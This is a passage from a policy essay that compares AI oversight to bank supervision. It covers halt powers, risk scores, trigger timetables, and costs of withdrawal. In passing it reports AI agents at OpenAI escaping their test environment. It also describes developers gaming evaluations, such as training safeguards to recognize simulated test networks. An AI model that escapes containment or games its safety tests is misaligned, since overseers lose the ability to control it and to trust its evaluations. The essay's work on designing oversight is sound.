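The number of authorities that can act also matters, because if only one federal agency can halt a model, nobody else can make up for its forbearance. Anthropic's position on this has changed. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal law that would override state rules on the safety matters it covered, though in a "surgical" way that left other issues to the states. In October a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, according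 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would give a developer a reason to stop even when its regulator did not insist.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same objection to embedded evaluators as Hill, and propose to turn them into supervisors. All participating developers would pay into a fund that an independent body administers, so no company would pay its own examiners. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Above them would be a person who does not report to the chief executive and could forbid three things:

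- starting a training run above a stated size
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

The time limits address a real weakness of bank supervision. The Federal Reserve's staff spent more than seven months on an informal agreement for Silicon Valley Bank and never issued it. If each of the three steps had a ten-day limit, a concern about an AI model would reach the top within a month. The list of powers is incomplete, though. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let its agents out of their test environment, so a power to forbid that decision would not have prevented the escape.

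The shared fund is also weaker protection than it seems. If five developers contributed equally, each would supply 20 percent of the supervisors' budget. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of OTS's fees, and senators thought that was enough to raise suspicion. Developers acting together could also withhold money from the fund, so someone else would have to set the contributions.

Developers could accept all of this by contract, without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American bank supervision began in a similar way. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that inspected members rumored to be in trouble, published the results, and could suspend or expel any that did not pass. But a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company that could lose years of work by stopping might withdraw, restructure or move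 the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and they would let the stops take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. That removes the fear of stopping alone, although it also lets every company wait for the others to sign. They expect that durable oversight will eventually need a statute.

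Their most useful idea for preventing forbearance is a smaller one: require the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and have somebody else review them. They draw this lesson from Credit Suisse, where FINMA had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest. American law requires a review only after a bank has failed at a high cost to the insurance fund, which would be too late for an AI disaster. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in recommending more records.

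### Safety buffers

A supervisor with every power may still wait. Mehta would tie restrictions to numbers, as capital rules do, and would apply them to models that developers use inside the company, which most rules about products miss. The first number estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

score = C × A × R.

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. The second number is the hours of hostile testing, which count for less if the testers work for the company or had limited access. The third is a rating of how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

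Mehta works through the example of an imaginary Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a score of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the calculation uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles the score, which penalizes the company for withholding information.

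| Measure | Model X | Line for the strictest group |
|---|---|---|
| Possible damage | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Testing, in weighted hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Consistency of safe behavior | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X fails on all three, which triggers restrictions short of a full halt. The developer must cut off most of the model's network access, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, and give it no new users or tools until outsiders have evaluated it. The FDIC placed similarly tight limits on weak savings banks in the 1980s, with fairly good results. All the thresholds in the example are illustrative, and nobody has yet tried the scheme.

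Mehta expects companies to game the numbers, as banks did by choosing favorable assumptions about their own risks. International rules now prevent a bank's own model from lowering its total below 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives, and Mehta wants standard tables for AI as well. The testing measure is open to similar gaming. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and each hour by the company's own testers counts as 0.3, so about 1,370 more of those hours would close the gap without any outsider testing the model. Mehta would discount hours that repeat old tests, which helps if someone can identify those hours.

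Another problem is that the relative scales can move a model out of the strictest group even though the model hasn't changed. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy rating falls from 0.85 to about 0.43 and its score drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵, which takes it out of that group. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, but would partly offset this effect by tightening all requirements when abilities rise quickly everywhere.

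### Supervising the company

Mehta would also create a "systemically important" tier for developers whose failure or compromise would do wide damage, with requirements based on everything the company does. There are good reasons to supervise the company as well as each model. The escape at OpenAI happened during internal training and testing, before there was a product to inspect. A company could also stay under a per-model limit by splitting the work between two models.

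Continuous supervision allows a different sort of rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to commit in advance to the reviews it must finish before the next step. An official can verify that a review is finished far more easily than that a model is dangerous. Like the approval of a training run, such a rule would hold back the next run until the checks were finished. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a team can finish on time without having understood the system.

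The drawback is that an order against a whole company does more harm than an order against one model, so officials have more reason to put it off. The label could also persuade lenders that the government would never let the company fail. Labels can be removed, too. The American council designated four non-bank financial firms as systemically important, but five years after the first designation, none remained on its list.

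### One trigger, step by step

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that requires a stated response. A trigger set in law would be harder to change than the ones developers have written for themselves, which they can remove. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policies contained commitments to pause, which a 2026 rewrite replaced with roadmaps and risk reports.

Suppose a law requires an agency to test every new model on 100 simulated company networks, with the model's safeguards switched on, and sets the threshold at 20 successful break-ins. The timetable below is adapted from the one for closing American banks.

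| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model breaks into 24 networks. The agency announces that it has crossed the line. |
| 2 | The developer must stop adding users and tools, even if it disputes the result. |
| 14 | A second team finishes a repeat test. |
| 21 | If the model crossed the line again, the agency must order its withdrawal, or its head must publish a signed waiver with reasons. |
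| 51 | The waiver expires. A second agency must agree to any renewal, which can last 60 days at most. |
| 111 | The agency can grant no more waivers. The developer must withdraw the model until it passes. |

The test is repeated because a model can reach the threshold by chance. A model that breaks into 15 percent of networks on average has about an 11 percent chance of breaking into at least 20 of 100 networks in a single test, but only about a 1 percent chance of doing so twice. Repeating the test also makes a dangerous model more likely to get through. A model that breaks into 25 percent of networks on average has a 10 percent chance of passing a single test and a 19 percent chance of passing at least one of two. It therefore makes sense to attach the mild response to the first test and the expensive one to the second.

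A developer could exploit the same luck by testing ten slightly different versions of the 25 percent model and submitting whichever scores lowest. There is about a 65 percent chance that at least one version would score below 20, so the agency would have to count every attempt. The developer could also train its safeguards to recognize the simulated networks, which would lower the score without making real networks safer. Or it could make a quick repair and ask the agency to treat the new result as the original one, much as IndyMac recorded capital it received in May as if it had arrived in March.

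The line also has to be low enough to allow for the lag between a model crossing it and the agency acting. Suppose a model scores 18 on January 1 and passes, but the developer's improvements add 4 points a month. It crosses the line at 20 in mid-January. The agency tests again on April 1, needs a month to report a score of 30, and takes two more weeks to act. By mid-May the model has been over the line for four months and would score 36. If real danger begins at 36, a line at 20 is just low enough. A line at 30 would have looked closer to the danger but come too late, as the 2 percent capital line did for many banks after 2007. Testing before every large update would shorten the lag, if the agency had enough testers.

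The signed waiver changes the official's own incentives. The official in the earlier example had even odds of leaving office before anything went wrong, and preferred to wait unless the blame for a disaster was more than 40 times the blame for a needless halt. If signing means the official will be blamed for a disaster even after leaving office, that threshold falls to 20 times.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", and officials who dislike signing could still find ways to avoid it. They can classify the reasons, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a record's content to be secret but never its existence. They can copy the same reasons into each renewal. Most simply, they can postpone the test, just as a bank supervisor who did not press for write-downs never saw the capital figure that would have forced a closure. The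 law could address this by treating a model as over the threshold if the agency has not tested it by a certain date. Developers would then suffer when the agency was short of staff, and would probably lobby for a larger agency budget.

### Making a halt cheaper

Officials also have less reason to postpone a halt if the halt itself would do little harm. In the earlier example, where a withdrawal cost $50 billion and the model had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, waiting was cheaper unless the damage would exceed $950 billion. If customers' preparations cut the cost of withdrawal to $20 billion, that threshold falls to $380 billion.

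Some customers have begun to prepare for a halt because their own regulators asked. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that bank regulators were asking banks whether they had exit strategies in case an AI vendor's system had a safety breach. But *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer that found most banks unprepared to stop a misbehaving model or report its failure. A bank that can't switch off a model itself will probably cope badly when a regulator does it.

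The developer can make a halt less disruptive by keeping an older model ready. In the earlier example, rivals had room for only 8 of the 30 requests that a halted model had handled, so 22 had to wait. If two-thirds of the customers can make do with the older model, it can handle 20 requests on the computers that the halted model freed. Rivals take 8 of the remaining 10, and only 2 wait. The technology for rerouting requests already exists, since Anthropic sends requests that trip Fable 5's security controls to Opus 4.8.

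A written plan is not enough, as Credit Suisse's full marks for resolution planning showed. A regulator could require the developer to hold a drill every few months, moving all its customers to the older model for an hour and publishing how many of their products stopped working. Mehta's version of a bank's living will, an emergency shutdown plan for each dangerous model, is also meant to find hidden dependencies before a crisis. Developers are unlikely to volunteer for drills, since a customer who has practiced leaving one model can more easily leave for a rival.

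Switching back to an older model doesn't help if it has the same fault, or if customers need an ability that only the new model has. Government agencies may need such an ability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. A government that uses a model this way has its own reasons to postpone a halt, so its agencies need the drills as much as banks do.

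### The case against automatic halts

The trigger described above would sometimes restrict safe models. If 40 models a year took the test and 38 of them had a true break-in rate of 15 percent, about four would be needlessly frozen each year, and one would be needlessly withdrawn about every two years. That might be tolerable, but the calculation covers only chance errors. If the test measures the wrong thing, a second team will repeat the mistake.

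The strongest reason to be wary of copying bank rules is that AI systems are hard to measure reliably. Krywko reports that they are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Mehta concedes that "AI capital" is harder to verify than a bank's, that there is no market price to indicate trouble, and that the proposed ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. A regulator might also stop looking for dangers that the official test leaves out, as the stress tests left out rising interest rates before Silicon Valley Bank failed. A trigger should therefore set the minimum an official must do and leave room to do more.

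Fixed costs favor large companies. If supervision cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but 0.25 percent from one earning $20 billion. Hill made the same point about banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should police themselves at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. Mehta would give small developers lighter duties and shared tools, which is fair to them, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

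Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Few people can test advanced models, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join a developer, and public records of private meetings. A long waiting period would make it harder for regulators to hire people who know the technology.

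The opposite danger is that a government could use safety powers against companies it dislikes. Mehta takes this seriously, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon makes it easy to imagine. A fixed trigger guards against this better than discretion does, because the same score leads to the same response whether or not officials favor the company. Hill also insists that examiners need binding standards as well as powers. Waivers would bring back some of the favoritism, though they would at least be issued under a published name.

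To limit abuse, Mehta would have the whole system expire unless the legislature periodically renewed it. That would protect companies from a hostile regulator, but it would also give them a regular chance to get rid of a strict one. In 1994, when few banks were failing, Congress dropped the numerical standards it had told bank regulators to set only three years earlier.
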